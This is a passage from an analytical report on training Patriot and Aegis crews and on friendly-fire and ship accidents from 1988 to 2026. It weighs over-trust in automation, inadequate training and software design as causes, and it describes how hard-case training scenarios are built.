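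There is no good reason to treat 5,000 hours as a rule. In 2014, the psychologists Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined earlier studies of practice and performance. They found that practice accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the differences between people in games, music and sport, and about 1% in the professions. The result for professions came from only a few studies, so it is weak evidence that practice hardly matters at work. But if people with similar amounts of practice can perform so differently, no single number of hours will mark when an operator becomes an expert.

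The Israeli and air traffic figures don't support the 5,000-hour benchmark either, because they are in calendar months. Norman's claim is about hours of practice, and Hawley and colleagues want those hours to be deliberate practice, which means working repeatedly on weak points with feedback from an expert. An operator who gets two hours of coached simulation a week will have only about 100 hours after a year in a unit. Hawley and colleagues observed that much Patriot training in units was closer to free play, in which crews ran through scenarios with nobody watching closely enough to correct them. A record of coached hours would be more useful to the Army than a 5,000-hour target or the length of a soldier's service.

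### What happens after certification

In the Israeli system, operators took periodic hands-on exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. An American air traffic controller who moved to another centre had to begin on-the-job training again, though an experienced one might finish it faster. Both organisations assumed that a qualification could lapse because skills fade or the job changes.

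A Patriot crew's job changes whenever the software does. *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, an entry in the Pentagon test office's annual report for fiscal 2009, describes how the Army tried out a new version with 102 critical tasks. The Army confirmed 19 tasks as written, made minor changes to another 19, rewrote 46 and could not test the remaining 18. Because more than three-quarters of the tested tasks changed, a crew certified on the earlier version would have had much to relearn.

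Crews also change members, though a crew's certificate belongs to a particular group of people. Hawley and colleagues stress that a group needs time together before it works well. If three soldiers each spend two years in the same crew and leave at different times, the crew gets a new member about every eight months. The new member may have every individual qualification but still not know when the officer expects to be told about a doubtful track.

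The Patriot unit in a test that began in May 2012 had many inexperienced operators, and skill varied widely across the unit. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, the Army had moved many of the unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. The transfers made sense for the deploying units, but they suggest that the Army did not have enough experienced operators for all its units.

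### The test office's record

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is independent of the Army, reports each year on major weapons programmes. In its Patriot tests, soldiers operate the system against simulated attacks and a few live targets. Its published summaries are short, but they are the best public evidence from outside the Army on whether Army training prepares crews to fight.

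The entry for fiscal 2007, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, covers a test of new software in 2006 and 2007. The software increased some operators' workload, and some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. After the next test, which ended in July 2010, DOT&E reported that the system's complexity had exceeded the operators' capabilities and training, and recommended that the Army train crews to the level of expertise the new version required.

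After the 2012–2013 test, DOT&E called the training "inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements" and said the same had been true in both previous tests. The transfer of experienced operators had made the problem worse. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2015 repeated the finding and urged the Army to make sure operators "are prepared to use the system in combat".

A full operational test followed in 2016 and 2017. Patriot hit all five of its live targets, but DOT&E again found the training inadequate for complex engagements. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E described "long-standing shortfalls" in training and added that the latest version had new problems in how well it suited its users, though the details are classified.

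These reports draw on four tests in about 11 years, so they do not provide a separate finding for every year. The 2015 report repeated results from the test that ended in 2013, and the 2018 report drew on the test that ended in 2017. The office reached much the same conclusion after each test, even though each involved a different version of the software. The shortage of experienced operators may explain part of the 2013 result, but it is unlikely to explain all four.

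The summaries leave out scores, which engagements counted as complex, and what the crews got wrong. The type of error matters because a crew that fires at a friendly jet needs different training from one that lets a cruise missile through. The public findings support Hawley's claim that standard training left crews unprepared, but do not show that the crews lacked the kind of judgement he has in mind.

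The 2017 result also shows why successful interceptions are a poor measure of a crew. The crew is supposed to hit the live target in a flight test, so the test does little to show whether they can recognise a friendly aircraft. DOT&E had repeatedly asked for flight tests with unannounced launches within longer time windows, which suggests crews had a fair idea of when to expect a target.

### The record after 2018

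Public information about training is scarce after 2018. DOT&E's fiscal 2019 assessment of Patriot dealt with cybersecurity. For THAAD, a related system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, DOT&E reported in fiscal 2020 that development tests had not fully addressed earlier deficiencies in training and documentation.

The Army is replacing Patriot's command equipment with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which lets crews use many different radars and launchers through one network. In a 2016 test, soldiers tried only basic air defence missions, partly because the software was immature and partly because they lacked training. DOT&E reported that 40% of operators surveyed said poor training was a problem. For most of one phase, the workstations showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying; Patriot crews had also struggled with false tracks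 in Kuwait 13 years earlier.

That test involved an unfinished system, so it is weak evidence about IBCS crews today. DOT&E put its findings from a second test in 2020 in a classified report. In *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, its entry for fiscal 2023, DOT&E said it had used the full operational test to assess whether training was adequate, but it put the result in another classified report. Its fiscal 2024 entry reported no change to the evaluation.

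*IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025) reports that soldiers using IBCS shot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles in a follow-on test in October 2025. The result is encouraging about the equipment, but it has the same limits as Patriot's five hits in 2017. For Patriot's new radar, DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* reports low reliability and long set-up times but contains no public finding on training.

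Outside scrutiny may weaken further. According to Legis1, Congress's audit office found in June 2026 that staff cuts had left DOT&E less able to oversee tests.

### What changed after 2003

By the mid-2010s, the Army's certification process included much of what its board of inquiry had found lacking. Experienced evaluators from outside the unit ran the air battles, added unexpected events and discussed the results with the crews. In 2014, the Air Defense School approved a trial of the method that Cobb and colleagues recommended, which adds an analysis of teamwork and expertise to the usual breakdown of the job into tasks. Simulation also improved. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* describes digital tools that inserted realistic targets into live Patriot batteries and put their operators through a simulated full-scale conflict.

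A newer interface may free some training time. In *Air Defenders Test Newest Patriot Missile Upgrades*, a sergeant who tried it in 2022 said soldiers would need to know only key words instead of memorising "a full database". Crews could gain a lot if the Army spends the hours saved on difficult engagements, but it could also shorten the course instead. Cobb and colleagues reported growing pressure across the services to cut initial training, partly to save money and partly to get soldiers into units sooner.

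Initial training had not grown much. The assistant's course lasted 19 weeks in 2006 and 20 weeks a decade later. Officers seem to have ended up with less Patriot training. In 2006 they received about four months of it in their basic course. By 2014–2016 the technical phase of that course lasted 12 weeks and also covered short-range air defence. The Army kept the Patriot part general because it assigned most new lieutenants to other kinds of unit.

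Yet in every crew that the researchers watched, a lieutenant sat in the control officer's seat and ran the engagements, though several warrant officers said they had done the job in the past. Many of the assistants were junior too. The position normally called for a sergeant, but the researchers saw specialists, one rank below, and in one case a private. The people who trained them in the batteries usually did so as an additional duty, often with little preparation for teaching.

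This is more direct evidence than the accident reports provide for Hawley's claim that the Army puts inexperienced people in key positions. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on a better course. The Army could put more Patriot warrant officers at the consoles, since they are usually chosen from experienced sergeants who know the system well. Hawley and colleagues recommend something similar, modelled on Army aviation, where warrant officers can fly for their whole careers while other officers move on to staff and command jobs.

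### In defence of drills and common standards

Rote drills are still useful, despite criticism of them, because a well-practised routine leaves people under pressure more attention for whatever is unusual. During a flight test in October 2012, Patriot's radar developed a fault, and DOT&E reported that the operators got the system back online in time for a normal engagement. A crew that had spent its training hours discussing ambiguous tracks might have been slower.

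A drill might even have saved White. The operators at Karbala needed a firm habit of reading out the track's speed before any launcher went to ready, which does not take deep expertise. They would have needed judgement at the next step, if the speed had looked right but the track was still false.

Hawley and colleagues would keep drills. They regard routine expertise, which is skill in expected situations, as the foundation for adaptive expertise, which is skill in situations a person has never met before. They criticize the Army for stopping at routine expertise. That criticism is fair, but the Karbala case suggests that some of the drills were also missing a step.

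Armies also need a minimum standard that they can apply to large numbers of people, and certification provides one. A battalion commander who receives a replacement operator from another base has to know what that person can do, and an expert's opinion of each soldier would be hard to compare across units. Without a common test, commanders might pass their favourites or lower the standard when they were short of crews.

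The Army can accept Hawley's argument and still certify its crews. The Israelis certify their operators, and so does the Federal Aviation Administration, which also relies on a mentor's judgement of whether an apprentice controller is ready. Hawley and colleagues ask for uniform standards based on how crews perform in whole scenarios of known difficulty. This is hard in practice because someone has to write enough scenarios, keep them secret and find qualified people to mark them, and those people are often the experienced operators whom deploying units want.

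### Too short, or aimed at the wrong test

Hawley's complaint combines two faults that need different remedies. Training may be too short for operators to learn the job, or it may prepare them for tests that leave out judgement. If the tests are at fault, an extra six months of training would mostly make crews faster at drills, and could also give them false confidence. Gary Klein and a colleague coined the word "experiosclerosis" for crews that consider themselves experts because they are good at routines.

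The comparison with Israeli training doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content, because Israeli training was both longer and more concentrated on the air battle. The Patriot force's own pre-deployment events are better evidence, and at that stage the bigger problem was the content of the test. Crews had plenty of time at the consoles but made a real decision in only about every other battle. Doubling the length of the event would have doubled the number of decisions, while writing two decisions into every battle would have quadrupled it without adding a day.

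The Army had not examined its operating procedures thoroughly before it wrote the tactics for the new software. In the 2012–2013 test, DOT&E found that the engagement procedures used against some threats had made the system perform worse. More practice would only have made crews follow those faulty procedures more reliably.

The bigger problem with the initial courses seems to be that they are too short. An assistant spends ten weeks on the air battle, and an officer spends part of a 12-week phase on it, which leaves little time for difficult cases after the basics. The Army could free up time by moving maintenance out of the assistant's course, but then someone else would have to fix the radar when it failed during an engagement.

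Ukraine's Patriot crews show what a short course can achieve with the right students. In early 2023, 65 Ukrainian soldiers trained on Patriot for about ten weeks at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and then practised further in Europe. Even at 60 hours a week, the Oklahoma course would have totalled about 600 hours, roughly an eighth of Norman's minimum. The system reached Ukraine in April, and in early May a Ukrainian Patriot shot down a Kinzhal, a fast air-launched ballistic missile that Russia had advertised as unstoppable. Patriot crews have since intercepted many other missiles.

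The Ukrainian students were experienced air defenders, and American officers at Fort Sill credited that experience for their quick progress. They already knew a good deal about how aircraft and missiles behave, so the course mainly had to teach them a new machine. Once home, they also got frequent practice against real attacks, which no peacetime crew gets.

Their success is strong evidence that a short course can produce an effective crew, and against requiring a fixed number of hours on Patriot itself. It doesn't show that ten weeks would be enough for a new recruit. If anything, it supports Hawley's emphasis on expertise, and suggests that much of that expertise can come from experience with another weapon.

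The Ukrainian crews' record is also mainly one of hitting enemy missiles. They have worked around far fewer friendly aircraft than the coalition crews in Iraq did, so they have had fewer chances to shoot one down, the mistake that killed White. They may still have done so in August 2024, when Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot during a Russian missile attack. A member of parliament blamed a Patriot, but the air force did not confirm this.

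## Naval accidents and recent friendly fire: does the explanation hold elsewhere?

Hawley based his explanation on Patriot, which is also the source of most of the military evidence so far. If over-trust and inadequate training are general problems with automated systems, they should appear in other accidents too. Three accidents involving American warships and the loss of three American jets over Kuwait in 2026 can be compared with the Patriot cases.

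### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, so an aircraft leaving it might have been coming to join the battle. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

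The ship's recordings show that the Vincennes's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly. The aircraft climbed the whole time and was at about 12,000 feet, flying at about 380 knots, when the ship fired. Its transponder was sending the code of a civilian flight. But sailors in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship fights, reported a military code that they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. They then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The captain, Will Rogers, remembered hearing figures of about 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, got no answer, and fired.

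The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had aimed the electronic challenge at the airfield when the airliner took off, and it stayed aimed there until someone moved it. The equipment was apparently still collecting replies from the airfield as the airliner flew away.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The Navy's inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort what they see to fit what they expect. Once the crew had heard "F-14", they expected an attack. Later analysts pointed to another possibility. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct data for the distant aircraft.

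Over-trust explains little of this. If the crew had believed the altitude on their consoles, they would have known the aircraft was climbing. Training that only taught them to be more suspicious of Aegis could have made the mistake more likely.

Aegis showed the aircraft's altitude accurately but made it hard to use. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a small screen and compare one reading with the next to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The naval analyst Steven Wills was therefore only partly right to draw the lesson that what people see on a screen can deceive them (interview with the American Homefront Project, 2025).

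The crew did trust one output, the military code, too much. To catch the error, they needed to know how the operator had aimed the challenge and to suspect that the reply came from somewhere else. Hawley's premise that checking a system well takes deep knowledge of it therefore fits the Vincennes much better than his complaint about blind faith in technology does.

It is less clear that more training would have helped. The ship had prepared for the Gulf before it deployed, but this was its first battle. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, followed the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. He may have had better judgement, but his ship was not in a gunfight. The inquiry found that Aegis had performed well and attributed the shootdown to mistakes the crew made under stress. It also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a battle. The Navy later funded years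 of research into how crews make decisions under stress.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The accident on the destroyer John S. McCain did not involve weapons, but its sailors also steered through a computer. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was approaching Singapore through heavy traffic. The helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, so the captain told a second sailor to take over the speed at the next console. When the crew transferred the speed controls, they unknowingly transferred the steering too. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported that the ship had lost steering, although the second sailor could have steered it from the other console.

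The crew then tried to slow down, but only one of the two propeller shafts slowed at first, because nobody had linked their controls. The ship swung left across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC. The two ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten American sailors died.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US transport accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also criticised the crew for losing track of what was happening and for not following the emergency procedure for lost steering.

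The board blamed the steering system too. The crew had it in a backup manual mode, which allowed the operator at one console to take control of the steering without the agreement of the operator at the other. The board recommended that destroyers with this system normally steer in its computer-assisted modes, which suggests that the crew's problem was not too much trust in automation.

The sailors on watch had trouble because they did not know how the controls worked. Some were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, where they had qualified on a different steering system, and the Navy's report found that their training had not made up for the differences.

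The accident also resembles the Karbala shootdown because, in both cases, people performed a simple action without knowing what it would do in the system's current mode. A crew that had practised transferring steering and speed control between consoles, and recovering from a botched transfer, would probably have found the fault within seconds, even without 5,000 hours of experience.

After the McCain and another destroyer, the Fitzgerald, hit merchant ships within about two months of each other, investigators found both crews badly trained, overworked and short of sleep, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). To find out how widespread the weakness was, the Navy tested 164 junior officers in ship-handling simulators in early 2018. All had recently qualified as officer of the deck, the person who runs the bridge on the captain's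 behalf.

Assessors had no concerns about 27 of the officers, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. The officers generally knew the rules for avoiding collisions but had trouble applying them. Most avoided close encounters, but those who got into one often did not know how to get out.

The Navy's test is some of the best evidence outside Patriot that certified people can lack the judgement their certificates imply. An accident inquiry examines only a crew that failed, and does so with hindsight, whereas the Navy tested a broad group of officers who had not had an accident, on situations they could face at any time in their job. The main weakness is that "some concerns" could mean almost anything from a clumsy radio call to a near miss. Even so, nearly one in five qualified officers fell into the worst category.

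### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Gettysburg, another cruiser with Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and nearly hit a second. Its job was to coordinate air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The Navy published a heavily redacted, 152-page investigation a year later.

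Two systems should have shown the ship's crew which aircraft were friendly, but both had been failing for weeks. One was Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The other was the equipment for the electronic challenge, known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several intermittent IFF faults, including out-of-date displays and replies that the system did not match with other data on the same aircraft.

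The ship had also spent little time with the aircraft it was protecting. It had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shootdown.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the fullest sequence of events. These times are in GMT, three hours behind local time:

- **About 5 p.m., 21 December.** The carrier launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning them, and the air defence plan for the night had not reached every unit.
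- **About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m.** Link 16 was down. The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders moved some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.
- **Later that evening.** As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.
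- **11:25 p.m.** Two F/A-18s were approaching the carrier to land. The Gettysburg's system had them marked as unknown, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship fired at the first jet, whose two crew members ejected just before the missile hit.
- **92 seconds later.** The ship fired at the second jet.

The crew of the second jet considered ejecting, but saw the missile's motor burn out and waited. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* credits the ship with stopping this missile, but the crew's description sounds more like a near miss. The Gettysburg was about to fire at a third jet when someone on board yelled "abort", according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025).

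Others in the strike group had evidence of the mistake. At 11:25, the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the Gettysburg had reported a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the strike group's battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for the admiral, took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

#### What the investigators blamed

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes them as saying that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The investigators also faulted the admiral in charge of the strike group for not stopping the shot at the second jet.

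They criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. More specifically, the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF equipment were working, according to wording quoted by Air Force Times.

This is an unusual kind of over-trust. The equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly was faulty, so Aegis marked them as unknown, not as missiles. The crew itself judged them to be missiles, treating the missing friendly label as a sign that no friendly aircraft was there. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had made much the same mistake when the aircraft's transponder did not reply.

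Whether each watchstander over-trusted the equipment depends on what they knew. Several told investigators that the IFF equipment often failed, which was a good reason to doubt it. But TWZ reports that those on duty during the shootdown did not know it was out of order that night. If nobody had told them, the ship's way of passing on faults was at least as much to blame as their attitude to technology. A rule that each watch must tell the next which identification systems are working would take little effort and would not depend on anyone's expertise.

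The investigators' case against Hodges has a similar difficulty. They judged his decision against all the information available to him, but also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. If he believed that every friendly jet had landed, firing at unknown objects heading for the carrier during a night of missile attacks was less foolish than it looks now. Their stronger point is that he could have found out beforehand about his ship's faulty equipment and his crew's weaknesses, and done something about both.

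#### Rushed training

The evidence about training supports part of Hawley's argument. According to the Associated Press, the report largely faults the sailors in the combat information centre for being poorly trained and relying too much on technology. Yet the strike group had passed its certification. A senior Navy official told reporters that commanders certify ships to deploy only if they are "manned, trained and equipped" for the mission.

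One member of the strike group said the units had only two days for one joint exercise at sea to prepare to fight together. When something went wrong, they had no time to try it another way and just had to say "that's done, that's done, and move down the list". Hawley similarly complained that the Army took completed drills as proof of readiness.

The investigators also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but failed to give "forceful backup" (the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake) "as expected, trained on, and certified". Certification evidently could not guarantee that a sailor would contradict a captain in the middle of an attack. It also doesn't explain why somebody did shout "abort" before the third shot.

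Hawley's remedy would have to change to fit this case. He writes mainly about crews who need to understand their own console. The Gettysburg's sailors needed that too, but they also needed practice with the carrier's pilots and staff. A useful hard case for them to practice together would have had real jets return to the carrier during a simulated missile attack, with Link 16 down and some friendly aircraft showing as unknown.

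Other problems had little to do with training. Some sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours. The Navy had tightened its rules on rest after the 2017 collisions, but John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on those rules, told WHRO that they did not apply in the same way to carrier strike groups. A Navy official told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF existed across the fleet, not just on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

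The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), gives a narrower explanation. It attributes the shootdown to too little integrated training and a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and cohesion in the strike group, and it does not mention the equipment. Readers who saw only this summary would conclude that the problem was almost entirely human.

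But the software fault does not explain the shootdown by itself. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and if the fault was as widespread as the official said, many of them must have had it. Only the Gettysburg is known to have shot down a friendly jet. Its crew may have faced a more confusing night than other crews did, but the ship's short time with the strike group probably mattered too.

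The Navy's response included 15 initiatives in combat training. It also took action against individuals. An official explained in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* that this could include removing a sailor's watch qualification and making them requalify. Requalification will achieve little if these sailors take the same test they had already passed.

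### Kuwait, 2026

Three US Air Force F-15E jets went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, on the third day of the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. The same day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

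Early reports disagreed about who had fired. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril* (2026) described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. But the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, and TWZ's report on the shootdown said the damage to one of the aircraft made air-to-air combat plausible. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had probably fired.

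The reports that a fighter shot down the jets look stronger, because two outlets got them from people who knew about the case, while New Lines did not say whose consensus it meant. But neither government appears to have published the findings of an investigation. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that data from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire. This confirms the type of loss but does not explain why it happened.

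Whether the case is relevant depends on who fired. If a Patriot crew fired, investigators would want to know which mode the system was in, how it had classified the jets and what the crew had checked. If a fighter pilot fired, the pilot picked out and attacked the targets, perhaps after bad information from ground controllers, and was not supervising an automated air defence system. That error may still involve poor training, but it would provide little evidence for or against Hawley's argument.

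New Lines treated the shootdown as a warning about artificial intelligence in weapons, but acknowledged that software, people or both might have been at fault. Nobody outside the investigation has enough information to draw that lesson or to blame the Kuwaiti crews' training.

American forces lost another jet in a similar way on 4 December 2026, when a US aircraft fired on an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected safely. The inquiry is also still open. The Pentagon's spokesman announced that the department will now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

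### The causes compared

| Case | What the system showed | Over-trust | Training | Equipment and design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The correct altitude, and a military code from another aircraft | Only of the code | Preparation for the Gulf, but no experience of battle | Displays that made a climb hard to see; a reused track number |
| McCain, 2017 | A wheel with no effect, because another console had the steering | No sign of it | Little training on the ship's controls, especially for borrowed sailors | A mode in which one console could take the steering without the other's agreement |
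| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets as "unknown" | Yes, in identification equipment that had failed | Little practice with the strike group; weak skills despite certification | Faulty IFF software; Link 16 outages |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Over-trust was a major cause of only one of the three accidents that investigators have explained. A lack of relevant practice or knowledge was more common, contributing to at least the McCain and Gettysburg accidents. Hawley's argument about training therefore applies to these accidents better than his diagnosis of blind faith does.

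But gaps in training are also the easiest cause to find. After any accident, investigators can find something the crew did not know or had not practised, and they rarely check whether other crews had the same gap without having an accident. The Navy's test of 164 officers and DOT&E's findings on Patriot avoid this problem.

The training problems on the McCain and the Gettysburg also differed. The McCain's sailors lacked basic instruction on their controls, which a short, competent course could have provided, whereas the Gettysburg's crew needed difficult practice alongside other units. Only the Gettysburg accident is a good argument for training on ambiguous situations, and even there a working IFF system might have made the crew's judgement unnecessary.

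### Ding's explanation: software development and procurement

All three accidents that have been explained also involved faults in equipment or design. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks explanations should begin there. In *Machine Failing*, he argues that the way armed forces buy and develop software sets its users up to fail, often decades before an accident.

Ding responds to two established theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, so that a small fault spreads quickly from one part to the next. His example is a false alarm in 1979, when American computers reported a huge Soviet nuclear attack after a training tape coincided with a brief circuit failure. According to the other theory, some organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they defer to experienced operators and learn from their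 failures. Studies of American nuclear-powered warships often support this more hopeful view.

Ding objects that both theories begin once a system is in service. By then, officials and contractors have decided what the software will do and what its users will see. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, developers settle the requirements, design the system, write the code and only then test it with users. If sailors then find a display confusing, changing its basic design is usually too expensive. Users and developers also have little contact after delivery, so reports of faults may take a long time to reach anyone who can fix them.

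He applies this to the Vincennes, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the McCain. His contrasting case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which relied on software from Kessel Run, a US Air Force organisation that develops programs in short cycles with frequent user feedback.

Ding's explanation corrects a habit in accident reports of judging software only by whether it did what its designers specified. Navy investigators found that the software on the McCain had worked flawlessly, and earlier investigators had praised the performance of Aegis on the Vincennes. Both judgements are true by that standard, but they are unhelpful if the designers specified a steering system that let sailors transfer control by accident, or displays that did not show whether an aircraft was climbing.

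He and Hawley differ mainly in what they would fix first. Hawley's causal model also starts with design decisions, and both men want engineers to revise a system after its users have tried it.

Ding's theory is better at explaining why a whole fleet is at risk than why one crew has an accident. Other ships had the Gettysburg's software fault, and Alpha Battery had the same Patriot system as Echo. Differences between the crews or the situations they faced must account for the rest. His choice of cases also makes it hard to judge how often the waterfall method leads to accidents. Most large military systems of that period, including many that worked well, came out of similar procurement processes. Kabul, the one success with a newer method, is a weak control for the other three cases because it is a single case and evacuation software has a different job from a missile system.

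His most persuasive example is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot system failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The system's timing calculations lost precision the longer its computer ran, so it searched for the missile in the wrong place. Technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

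Better contact between developers and soldiers would have corrected that assumption. A clear instruction to restart the computer every few hours would also have corrected it, and following one takes no expertise. General experience at the console would have helped little, because the operators could not see on their screens that the timing had drifted, and only the specialists knew what to tell them.

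## Practice on hard cases: how it is built and how well it works

Few operators will see on duty the kind of track that led a Patriot crew to shoot down the Tornado, so instructors have to build such tracks for practice. Hawley's remedy depends on how well instructors can do this, and on whether crews who master the practice cases also do better on cases nobody anticipated.

### What makes a case hard

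A hard case is an ambiguous situation that no drill settles. Instructors can more easily create other kinds of difficulty, such as by putting forty missiles on the screen or breaking a launcher in the middle of an attack. The crew will struggle with these, but it needs speed and teamwork more than judgement if every track has the right label and the rules cover what to do with each.

One way to tell a hard case from one that is only fast or crowded is to freeze the exercise and give a competent crew ten minutes with the screen. If the case is hard, they will still be unsure and will want to know something the screen doesn't show. Otherwise, they will then be able to name the right action at once.

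The Army's gunnery tables seem to get harder mostly by adding speed and crowding. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe how one Patriot battalion used them. New soldiers had 90 days to show that they could fight a low-intensity air battle, 180 days for medium intensity and 270 for high. Because a more intense battle is not necessarily more ambiguous, a crew might pass all three stages without ever meeting a friendly jet that the computer has labelled as a missile. Hawley and Mares thought the programme had an excellent structure, but experts often told them that the 180-day certificate was really a "learners permit".

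Patriot experts can readily suggest harder problems. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes nine kinds of situation that force a crew to make a real decision, based on the answers of 26 experts. Some, such as a swarm attack, are hard partly because there are many tracks on the screen. Others are hard even with few tracks. For example, a supposed ballistic missile may be moving too slowly, or a crew may be ordered to engage an enemy aircraft whose track has merged with a friendly one.

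### Unbriefed surprises

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance after the 2003 shootdowns. Its full 2004 report is classified, but a public extract recommends training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". It matters that the surprises are unbriefed, because a crew told that an exercise will include a mislabelled jet will spend the exercise looking for it. They will get some practice at judging tracks, but none at noticing a problem they did not expect.

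An obvious way to follow this advice is to copy the two shootdowns into the simulator. Hawley and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because the next surprise may be different. They cite Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied how people control complex machinery. He gave three reasons why training may not prepare operators for extreme situations:

- Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has discovered.
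- Engineers can predict some faults without knowing how the system will behave when they occur.
- An abnormal event becomes routine once it enters the training programme and trainers repeat it.

Suppose a battalion adds a descending jet that the system labels as a missile to every exercise. The first time, the crews argue about it. By the fourth time, they have a rule to hold fire on any track that descends towards a friendly airfield and does not answer the electronic challenge. The case has become a routine drill, and the rule could lead them to hold fire on a real missile that takes the same path.

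Gary Klein's theory of expert decisions helps explain why this happens. Under time pressure, experts recognise a situation as a familiar kind, recall what worked before, and quickly imagine doing it again to check that it would work this time. They rarely list and compare options. Practice on hard cases gives operators more situations to recognise, but it may not help with a situation unlike any of them. In that case, an operator has to notice that nothing familiar fits, and then stop and reason.

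Instructors therefore need a wide variety of cases. The label might be wrong in one exercise, a report from another unit in the next, and the crew's own settings in a third. In many exercises nothing should be wrong, or crews will learn to assume that every odd track in the simulator is a trick.

### Building an exercise

Hawley and colleagues recommend a method called the scenario-based training cycle, which they adapted from earlier work on decisions under stress. The shootdown at Karbala suggests an example. Several batteries seemed to confirm the same missile, but their reports may not have been independent. A trainer could turn that problem into an exercise in six steps:

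1. Analysts study the job and find that crews use reports from neighbouring batteries to confirm a track.
2. They write a learning objective: before treating a report as confirmation, the crew finds out whether it comes from a different radar.
3. A scenario writer scripts an event that calls for this skill. A neighbouring battery reports the same missile, but only because it has read the label on the shared data network.
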